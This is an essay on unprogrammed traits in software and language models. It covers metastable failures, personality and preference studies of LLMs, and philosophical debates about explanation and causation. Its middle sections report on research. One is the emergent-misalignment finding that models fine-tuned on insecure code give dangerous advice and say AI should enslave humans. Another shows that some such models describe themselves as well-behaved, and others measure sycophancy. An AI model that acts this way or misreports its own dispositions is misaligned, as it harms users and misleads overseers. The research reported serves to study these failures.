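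The trait is the service's disposition to stay down after a shock when the load is above 500. Unlike the outage, which is an event, the disposition is present even on days when nothing goes wrong. It is not written into either the retry code or the queueing code. A programmer who tested the service and the users' software separately would find that both met their specifications.

Bronson and colleagues took their examples, in simplified form, from failures at Facebook. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports from other organisations and studied 22 cases from companies of all sizes in depth. Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

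In 2021, engineers mostly dealt with such failures after they happened, with a separate fix for each kind. Bronson and colleagues described building systems that could withstand kinds not yet seen as an open problem. More recent work tries to identify the risk before an outage happens. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulators and scaled-down test versions of a service to predict the conditions under which it could get stuck. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model that predicts whether a given system has any states in which it could get stuck. For the invented service above, one multiplication shows when it is at risk, but an engineer would need to suspect the retries already to know which calculation to do.

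## Whether trained language models have consistent traits

Nobody can read a language model's weights the way an engineer reads source code, so most of the evidence that a model has a trait comes from its behaviour. This evidence is hard to interpret because a model will adopt almost any persona its prompt suggests. For example, a model asked to write as a nervous accountant will sound nervous, but the nervousness comes from the prompt.

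A trait should stay the same when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. It should also predict untested behaviour, as its definition requires. A model that describes itself as cautious should act cautiously too, but the definition doesn't require accurate self-description. A model could be reliably reckless while describing itself as cautious, and its recklessness would still be a trait, although it would not show up in any questionnaire.

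### What personality questionnaires measure

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two questionnaires about these traits, one with 300 statements and one with 44. The models rated statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a five-point scale. Each statement came in a separate prompt, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

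The researchers combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the scale, which made 1,250 versions of each questionnaire. They then checked whether the versions that produced high extraversion scores on one questionnaire also did so on the other. For the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the average correlation between scores on the two questionnaires was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. For base models, which have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was between −0.01 and 0.05.

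The figure of 0.90 shows less about the model's own traits than it seems to. One of the prompts includes the instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description", followed by a description of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The 1,250 versions are therefore more like parts played by one actor. If the sociable characters score high on both questionnaires, this shows that the model plays sociability consistently, but not whether the model itself is sociable.

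Serapio-García and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt particular personalities, using 104 adjectives at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the questionnaire scores followed the requested level closely, and in the most capable models the requested personality also showed in social media posts the models wrote. This is useful for giving a chatbot a chosen manner, but whoever wrote the prompt specified and intended that manner, so it isn't an unprogrammed trait in any of the three senses.

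### When self-description and conduct disagree

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) left out the biographies and used default prompts to compare six base models with their versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied about 40% less when the researchers repeated the questions under different prompts and settings, so on this evidence alone the self-descriptions look like traits.

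The researchers then gave behavioural tasks to 12 fine-tuned models. In one, which measures risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In another, the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. If it switches sides, it scores higher for sycophancy. Psychologists have linked certain traits to certain behaviour in people, finding for example that agreeable people conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

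One model, Qwen3 235B, the largest of the Qwen models, did better, with 82% of the links between self-report and conduct in the same direction as in humans, a result distinguishable from chance. But if none of the twelve models had a real connection between self-report and conduct, and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass a 95% test is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) and GPT-4o (68%) also scored above half, so there may be a weak effect in large models that this experiment was too small to establish.

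Han and colleagues also tested the effect of telling models to be agreeable. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt contained this instruction by at least e^3.6, or about 37, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by at most e^0.32, or about 1.4. So the instruction greatly changed what the models reported about themselves but had little effect on whether they gave in to a user. This is compatible with the social media posts, because writing a friendly post resembles filling in a questionnaire much more than holding a position under pressure does.

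Han and colleagues conclude that current training shapes outputs rather than dispositions. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to its behaviour. A model that gave in to users at the same high rate under every prompt would be consistently sycophantic, even if this were unrelated to its answers about agreeableness. Models could also have stable traits that don't correlate with each other in the way human traits do.

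The agreeable self-description is a small but fairly stable trait. Like nearly everything a trained model does, it is unwritten. Developers probably intended and targeted it, because they fine-tune chatbots to be pleasant and helpful, and the change appeared with fine-tuning.

### Preferences between outcomes

Researchers can ask a model to describe itself in a questionnaire, or they can make it choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

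They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for the choices. In their model every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When such numbers fit the choices well, the choices behave as if they came from a single ranking.

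The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible results are circular. In the largest models, the share was below 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers to open-ended questions. When asked which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, for instance, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

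The best-known result compared the utility of human lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve U = a ln N + b for each country, where U is the utility of saving N lives there, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life appeared to have about the same utility as ten American lives.

That exchange rate can exaggerate a slight preference when a is small, meaning that the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's choices. If two countries' curves have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their values of b. A rate of ten therefore needs a gap of 2.3a. If a is 0.1, the gap is only 0.23, and with variances of 0.5 the model would choose the favoured country in about 59% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives. These values are invented, but the formula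 is the one that Mazeika and colleagues used.

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted GPT-4o to rank nationalities, so this ranking, if it is a trait, is unwritten and unintended. It is much less clear that the ranking is untargeted. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different companies' models become more alike as the models improve, and they suspect that shared training text causes this. If so, the text may already contain the valuations.

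### Whether the preferences depend on the question

GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappears when the model can say it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparisons for the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

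Khan and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion surveys shifted when the options ran from low to high instead of high to low, or when the model had to answer with a number instead of words. These shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. When models compared cover letters, some ratings depended on whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to how the question is asked.

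That conclusion is too strong for the ranking of lives. Developers train models to give even-handed answers about nationality, so "No preference" could be a learned reply that hides a real preference. That preference would matter if someone used the model for a task where it had to choose. Khan and colleagues do show that GPT-4o tends to favour some countries only when it has to choose one.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested more generally how much the answer options matter. For each of 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first by asking the model directly which of two values matters more, and then by its decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the model had to pick a side in both tests, the agreement between the two rankings varied greatly across models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2.

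The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the direct questions allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends", probably because weak preferences, which are mostly noise, drop out of the ranking, and the strong ones that remain do predict decisions. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The models gave neutral answers so often that few decisions remained from which to build a ranking, so the drop doesn't show that their values and decisions conflict. Someone could report any of these three results as the agreement between what models say and what they do.

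Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the forced choice but varied the outcomes by degrees. They made 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step had more of whatever made the outcome desirable (or undesirable). In an invented example, a reserve might protect one rare species at the bottom of a ladder and every species in a region at the top. Models compared each step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model should choose the reserve that protects every species over an unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses the reserve that protects one. A ladder passes against a given statement only if the model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls from one step to the next.

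Sixteen model versions passed in 59.5% of cases on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. When they compared two steps of one ladder directly, they ordered them correctly 97% of the time, so they could distinguish better steps from worse ones. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. If the seven rates were all different and in random order, only one case in 5,040 would pass.

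In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat line never falls and therefore passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but Ajavi and colleagues found a significant upward trend in only 58.0% of its cases. At least 22% of its cases must therefore have passed without a clear response to the improvement. That may be reasonable if the other outcome is far better or worse, but it isn't much evidence of an orderly set of values.

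The results don't support the claim that models become coherent as they get larger. Ajavi and colleagues tested some models both with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The table gives the share of cases that passed for those models.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
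| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one in both columns. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, helped two other models slightly, and lowered GLM-4.5's score. Still, the choices were not random, since for about 95% of the ladders, a statement's position helped predict choices that the researchers had held back from the analysis. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores the possibility that such choices can be partly orderly because they follow several rankings rather than one.

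### Whether preferences predict anything else

Predicting a model's further choices between A and B is a fairly easy test of a preference ranking, because the new questions look just like the old ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. In one version of the prompt, this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other it was one from the bottom third.

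A panel of other language models, which did not see the prizes, compared the results. The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, because when a prompt simply urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the urging. When the prompt described the model as "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2%.

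In one contrary result, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no prize attached when winning would fund something plainly harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. So the consequences named in a prompt can affect how well a model works. They had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and this aversion also affected the quality of the models' essays. Nobody programmed the aversion explicitly, but developers intend a general reluctance to help with harm and target it in training.

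The fitted preferences therefore describe how a model tends to answer a certain form of question. They support predictions about new questions of that form, and some about open questions and dilemmas, but so far none about how hard a model works. Calling them "values" implies predictions beyond what the model's choices have shown.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The strongest evidence of an unprogrammed trait in a language model comes from an experiment in which fine-tuning changed a model's conduct in a way that the training examples did not show. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. "Misalignment" here means acting against what developers and users want.

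The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to people who had only said they were bored. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the share was about 6%. The 20% therefore partly reflects the choice of questions, but 6% is still far above the original model's rate.

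Two controls narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same sort of requests with secure code, and the resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect. In the other, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. This model also gave almost no misaligned answers, so insecure code is not enough either. The effect depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

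A later version in *Nature* (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases in some models. Other groups have produced the effect with different data and models.

This trait is unwritten. It is also unintended, because Betley and colleagues set out to train a model to write insecure code, not to threaten people. It is untargeted with respect to the fine-tuning, because the examples contained only code and the objective rewarded only a close match to them. The same can't be said with respect to the original training text, which contains many villains and much malicious advice. One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned to imitate from such text.

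### How consistent the resulting character is

If fine-tuning brings out a malicious character, the model should also describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026). They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different set of bad examples: insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, harmful legal advice and harmful security advice. They asked the models 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and had another model rate the harm in each answer.

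All six models became more harmful, but they described themselves differently. The researchers showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled. The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice picked the badly behaved one in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice picked the well-behaved one every time.

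These last three models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively. These figures need care because a model is much more likely to give a harmful answer in ten attempts than in one. If a model had the same independent chance p of a harmful answer on every attempt at every question, the expected share of questions with at least one harmful answer would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For the model trained on insecure code, 65% corresponds to a p of only about 10%. The true chance surely differs between questions, but the calculation shows how a model whose answers are mostly harmless can still give at least one harmful answer to most questions over ten attempts.

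Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented one and asked which it was more likely to give. The model trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Because the invented answer was always the opposite of the real one, the model was picking the harmless answer in most cases. The three models that had identified with the badly behaved system tended to pick the harmful one. The task therefore confirms how each model describes itself, but is weak evidence of whether it recognises its own work.

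The researchers used a single random seed for all their training runs, so the split might have been an accident of those runs, but it appeared again when they trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same six sets. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice identified with the badly behaved system in 95%, 81% and 76% of trials, respectively. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the well-behaved one in 99%, 90% and 86%. Nobody yet knows what property of the examples causes the difference.

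The split isn't complete, because the models' self-descriptions also shifted somewhat towards misalignment. On a scale from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned), the three Qwen models that identified with the well-behaved system rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. But a developer who relied on asking them which system they resembled would have declared all three safe.

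The broad misconduct in these experiments is no longer unintended, because Weckauff and colleagues chose the six sets knowing that they produced it. It is still unwritten, and it is still largely untargeted except where the questions come close to the training data, as when a model trained on bad medical advice answers a question about dangerous advice. The favourable self-descriptions from three of the models are harder to classify, because the original model gave them too and the fine-tuning only failed to remove them.

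### Two copies of Claude in conversation

People found another trait by reading transcripts, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's testing before release, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given little or no instruction. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, sometimes with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations drift towards from many starting points.

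The drift also occurred in some tests where the model had a particular task or role, including harmful ones. About 13% of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. This is better evidence of a trait than drift between two copies of a model with nothing else to talk about, because a model with a task has a reason to stay on the subject.

The conversations do not show that Claude Opus 4 has a strong spiritual leaning in ordinary use. Each copy's output is the other copy's input, so a small tendency can build on itself, much as a group of routers grows by absorbing its neighbours. If each turn made a theme 10% more prominent (an invented figure), nobody would notice in a single answer, but after 30 turns the theme would be about 17 times as prominent (1.1³⁰). A tester could therefore miss the trait by looking only at single answers, and would overestimate it by looking only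 at self-conversations.

No one programmed the drift, and Anthropic says it did not train for such behaviour. It is an open question whether training targeted the drift indirectly. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and curious, and either quality might be enough to produce the drift when a partner with the same training returns and amplifies it.

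## Tracing every step and explaining the pattern

Anthropic could in principle record every multiplication that two copies of Claude performed during a conversation. This component-level trace, a complete record of the steps from one input to one output, would show how each word was produced, including the first mention of cosmic unity. But it would not by itself explain why so many conversations drift toward the same themes, because a trace of another conversation would contain different words and numbers.

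A trace also mixes the steps that mattered with those that didn't. If the chess program moves its queen on move four, the trace lists the scoring of that move alongside the routine that updates the clock on the screen. To find out which steps the move depended on, a programmer has to change one and see whether the program still moves its queen. With the code and enough patience, she can do this for any single game, but she may still not know what all the games with an early queen move have in common.

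### Two black boxes

In Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992), scientists can trace every step of a system and still can't explain the pattern. A long copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing *a* makes the red light flash, and pressing *b* makes the green one flash. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so the scientists expect to find one kind of signal for *a* and another for *b*, perhaps a low voltage and a high one.

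Instead, each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a different pattern every time. Box B contains an ordinary supercomputer with a huge program and database. It performs a few billion operations on each message and ends with a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green. The scientists can explain each of these operations. The computer stores a copy of every message, so its memory is slightly different each time and it almost never goes through the same states twice. The scientists nevertheless find that a message that has once given red always gives red.

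Changing even one bit of a message nearly always turns on the amber light, and so does sending almost any random string. Nobody can tell which light a new message will produce without running it through box B or working through the program by hand. Some theorists are tempted to call red and green emergent properties.

Box A contains a different make of supercomputer, running a different program. At each press it reads a clock that ticks millions of times a second, and the reading determines which routines it runs and in what order. That explains why the messages never repeat, but not why those from button *a* turn the light red. The scientists also discover that the wrong light comes on about once in a billion presses.

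Then the two programmers who built the boxes arrive. Al spent years filling box A with true statements about baseball, the weather, biology and history, and added a program that derives further truths from them. Bo did the same with box B, in another programming language. When somebody presses *a*, box A picks a statement it has stored or can derive, translates it into English and sends it in ASCII, a standard code for representing letters as bits. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. When somebody presses *b*, box A sends a statement it classes as false. Red means that box B has classed the sentence as true, green that it has classed it as false, and amber that the message is not a proper English sentence.

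Now anyone can write a message that gives red, such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts", or green, such as "New York is the capital of Spain". We can also see why tampering usually gives amber. The ASCII codes for H and I differ in one bit, so a single change can turn "Houses" into "Iouses", and box B gives amber for misspellings. The codes for b and c also differ in one bit, but changing "A cat is a mammal" to "A bat is a mammal" should still give red. The rare wrong lights presumably come from statements on which the two databases disagree.

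### A very complicated syntactic property

Dennett concludes that there is no hope of explaining the regularity without semantic terms (terms about meaning, such as "true" or "believes"). Some philosophers in the fable object that the boxes only shuffle bits. In their view, red and green are syntactic properties, which depend on how the symbols are arranged and not on what they mean. These properties are very complicated and happen to look like truth and falsity.

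Dennett accepts that some such property exists but replies that the objectors cannot state it, although young children can easily produce examples of it. He argues that only a semantic description specifies the property compactly and lets people generate new cases. He also has Al and Bo ask what the objectors would have said if the scientists had found the two men inside the boxes, playing the same trick by hand. The objectors would presumably have agreed that the relevant property was truth, or what Bo believed to be true. But Dennett thinks Bo's brain also responds only to the form of its inputs, so an equally inscrutable syntactic property would describe his behaviour. Anyone who dismisses meaning in the boxes on these grounds would have to dismiss it in Bo too.

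The objectors could have given a better answer by defining a red string as one for which box B's program outputs 1. That definition is syntactic and exact, and unlike "true in English", it covers the sentences that box B gets wrong. Dennett's own characters end up with a more cautious semantic definition, roughly a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes".

However, the exact definition only describes box B. It gives no reason why box A, with other hardware and another program, keeps sending strings that meet it. The reason is that Al and Bo both filled their databases with facts about the same world. This explanation applies to cases that nobody has traced. If a third programmer filled a box with the contents of a French encyclopedia and made it send its statements in English, they should nearly all give red. If Bo changed his entry for the capital of Spain to New York, the sentence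 about New York should change from green to red. (Whether the truth of a sentence helps to cause the red light is a further question.)

### The case for starting from the parts

A reductionist about programs holds that the components and how they fit together are enough to explain what a program does. This is true of every step of a working program. The reductionist can also explain a pattern without listing traces. Floyd and Jacobson explained why routers synchronize from the rule for restarting one router's timer, and that rule accounts for all such networks. In the sorting lists, knowing that bubble cells swap only with their neighbours was enough to calculate how many errors a frozen cell would cause. Dennett's fable is a good argument against explaining a pattern by traces alone, but a much weaker one against explaining it by the parts.

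Reductionists also suspect that talk about wholes often replaces explanation. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Hillis (1988) discussed the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would begin to think, much as snowflakes form from water molecules. He called this hope seductive because it would let people build intelligence without understanding it. But he complained that the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work. He thought the concept stayed popular partly because it offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul", letting people believe in physical causes while denying that anyone could explain thought by its parts.

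Developers have since built very capable systems from large networks without first understanding intelligence, so the hope of doing this was more reasonable than Hillis thought. His complaint about the word "emergent" still holds, because developers got their guidance from training methods and scaling laws, and calling ChatGPT's goblins emergent would not have led anyone to check the reward signal.

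Hillis thought that some things could be explained without starting from the smallest parts. He expected that people could study symbolic thought without considering the system that supports it, just as they can study Mendel's rules of inheritance without the details of metabolism.

### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the computational theory of a process from its algorithm and its physical implementation. His example was a supermarket cash register. The computational theory covers what the register does, which is addition, and why addition is the right operation. The conditions a bill should meet define addition mathematically: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

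The algorithm might be to write the prices in Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The implementation could be transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr also mentions a machine that Hillis and a colleague built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses using an algorithm that cannot lose.

A trace of the cash register's transistors would show how it got from 3 and 4 to 7. The order in which items are entered never changes the total, which follows from the theory of addition and holds for every machine that adds correctly. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

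When he asked himself whether the levels were really independent, he answered "Not really", because the choice of algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Similarly, physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, but they also try to show that this description is consistent with the behaviour of the particles. He did think that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two levels. The afterimage of a light bulb comes mainly from the physical mechanism of vision. An explanation of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two positions must mention its two equally plausible interpretations.

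Marr's scheme sorts some software traits well. The limit of 35 users depends heavily on the size and speed of the memory. In the version of CHESS that tries its lowest-rated pieces first, the early queen comes from the algorithm. The top level fits such traits less well, because it concerns why a computation is appropriate to its goal, and an early queen is not appropriate to winning at chess. To explain an unintended trait, people have to look at how the program works or how it came to be that way.

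### Ants and dominoes

Hofstadter's dialogue "Ant Fugue", in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argues more thoroughly for explaining a system as a whole. An anteater describes his conversations with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. She is intelligent although her ants are not, and he reads her thoughts from the changing patterns of their trails. He compares this to reading a novel by Dickens. Nobody can understand the book by matching each letter with an idea, because the meanings belong to words and larger units. A storm had broken up an earlier colony with a different character, and its surviving ants later formed Aunt Hillary. Someone who studied each ant separately could not have told which of the two colonies it belonged to.

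A reductionist can reply that the arrangement of the ants is also a fact about the parts. Epstein said much the same about bees. So the story of the two colonies refutes only someone who lists the ants and leaves out their relations. The comparison with the novel is harder to answer, because the complete order of the letters is on the page, yet a reader who looks at them one at a time still misses the plot.

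Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* describes a later example of Hofstadter's, a computer made of toppling dominoes that factorises whole numbers. Somebody enters 641, the dominoes fall, and one particular domino stays up. A list of which dominoes fell, and in what order, would be a correct account of that run, but it is more informative to say that the domino stayed up because 641 is prime. If the domino falls only when the machine finds a factor, we can also predict from this explanation that it will stay up for 643, the next prime, and fall for 639, which is 9 × 71. The explanation assumes that the machine factorises correctly, which somebody has to establish from the layout of the dominoes.

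### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what people can learn from complete access to a system's parts. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and written a simulator that computes the state of each one. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

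Engineers already know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of its registers (small internal stores) or adds two numbers. The adding circuit consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to a similar explanation.

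Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does from what a person or animal can't do after damage to it. The researchers imitated this by disabling one transistor at a time, forcing it to stay switched on, and checking whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

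The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding bits, and none is specialised for a game, though an unwary researcher might conclude that the 186 include "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that, of the three games, only Pitfall uses a certain kind of subtraction while it starts up. A transistor needed for that subtraction would look like a Pitfall transistor until somebody tested another game that also used it. All three games run on the same chip and differ in the code that it reads from memory.

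Observing the chip without damaging it was no more reliable. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five the researchers examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. The researchers also used Granger causality, a method that checks whether past values of one signal improve predictions of another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

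Some of the results reflected real features of the chip. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all its transistors to six components, some of the components matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But these features don't explain how the chip computes.

### Whether better methods would have worked

The experiment leaves open whether someone could work out the chip from its parts. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, the hospital and research institute where Kording worked, points out that the two researchers did not try every existing method and that chips differ from brains in many ways. The researchers also simulated only the first ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

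Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging a transistor would reveal more about its function if the chip performed the same arithmetic operation at every step than if it ran a whole game. Neuro4ML, an online course, adds that disabling several elements at once may be more informative. If either of two components can do a job, removing one has no effect, and only removing both shows that they matter. But the chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, so a researcher needs some idea of which ones to try.

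*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording agree that theory is the most obvious thing that could have helped, since someone who knows about adders can look for them. A guess that a circuit is an eight-bit adder is easy to check. The adder takes two eight-bit numbers and a carry, which makes 2^17, or 131,072, possible inputs, and a simulator can test them all. Once someone has a guess, complete access to the parts lets them confirm or refute it with certainty.

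An explanation of this kind should also cover how a system produces its outputs from its inputs. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the study and requires a summary of both what function a circuit computes and how it computes it. Two adders can give the same answers by different methods, and a fault may then affect them differently.

The reply about better methods is therefore sound, but it supports Marr as much as the reductionist, because those methods start from a guess about what some larger part of the system does. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that there is little evidence on how well the usual methods find what neuroscientists are looking for, and proposes testing them on artificial networks. A trained network is a harder test than the chip in one respect,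 because it has no engineer who designed its internal parts and can supply the right answer.

### Two meanings of "fully explained"

When reductionists call a program fully explained, they usually mean that its components and their connections account for every output. By that standard, the scientists in Dennett's fable had fully explained the boxes before Al and Bo arrived, and Jonas and Kording had fully explained the chip before they began. Holists mean that somebody can identify which inputs lead to the same kind of output, say why, and work out what change would stop it, so they would say the scientists had not yet explained the red light at all.

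Both claims about the boxes are true, and each side can accept the other's claim without giving up its own standard. An explanation can meet the holist's standard without referring to wholes. The router's timer rule concerns a single component, but it meets the standard because it shows which networks will synchronise and why random delays prevent synchronisation.

OpenAI has all the weights of its models and can recompute any of their answers step by step, but it still had to search for the cause of the goblins.

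## Whether a trait can be a cause

Someone who beats a chess program may say, "It lost because it brings its queen out early." The habit seems to be a cause of the defeat, but it might only summarise many smaller causes, because a trace of the game accounts for every move without reference to the habit.

The remark gives at least some information, whereas "It brought its queen out early because it tends to" would give almost none, since the tendency consists in making such moves. A program could have the tendency and still win, so people can check whether losses are more common when it is present. It is harder to say whether the tendency itself could cause a loss.

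### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that it could not. His target was the view that mental states cause behaviour although they are not identical to physical states. Applied to the chess program, the argument has four premises:

1. The states of the components fix the trait. Two copies of the program with the same instructions and stored values, playing the same opponents, can't differ in whether they have the habit.
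2. Every component event has a sufficient cause among earlier component events. When the program writes a move into memory, its instructions, stored values and input are enough to make that happen.
3. Component events don't systematically have two separate sufficient causes. Two bullets may occasionally hit a victim at the same moment, but it would be very odd if something like that happened at every step of a program. If the components are enough, nothing separate from them is also a cause.
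4. The trait is distinct from the component states. The four versions of CHESS, for example, share a habit but not the components that produce it.

The trait therefore doesn't cause any component event. The defeat consists of component events, such as the changes in memory that record a checkmate, so the trait doesn't cause the defeat either. On this argument, the trait can still be real and useful for prediction, but it has no effects.

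The first two premises are harder to reject for a program than for a brain. Someone who believes in strong emergence could reject the second, but there is no evidence of strongly emergent behaviour in programs. Most replies therefore concern the other two premises.

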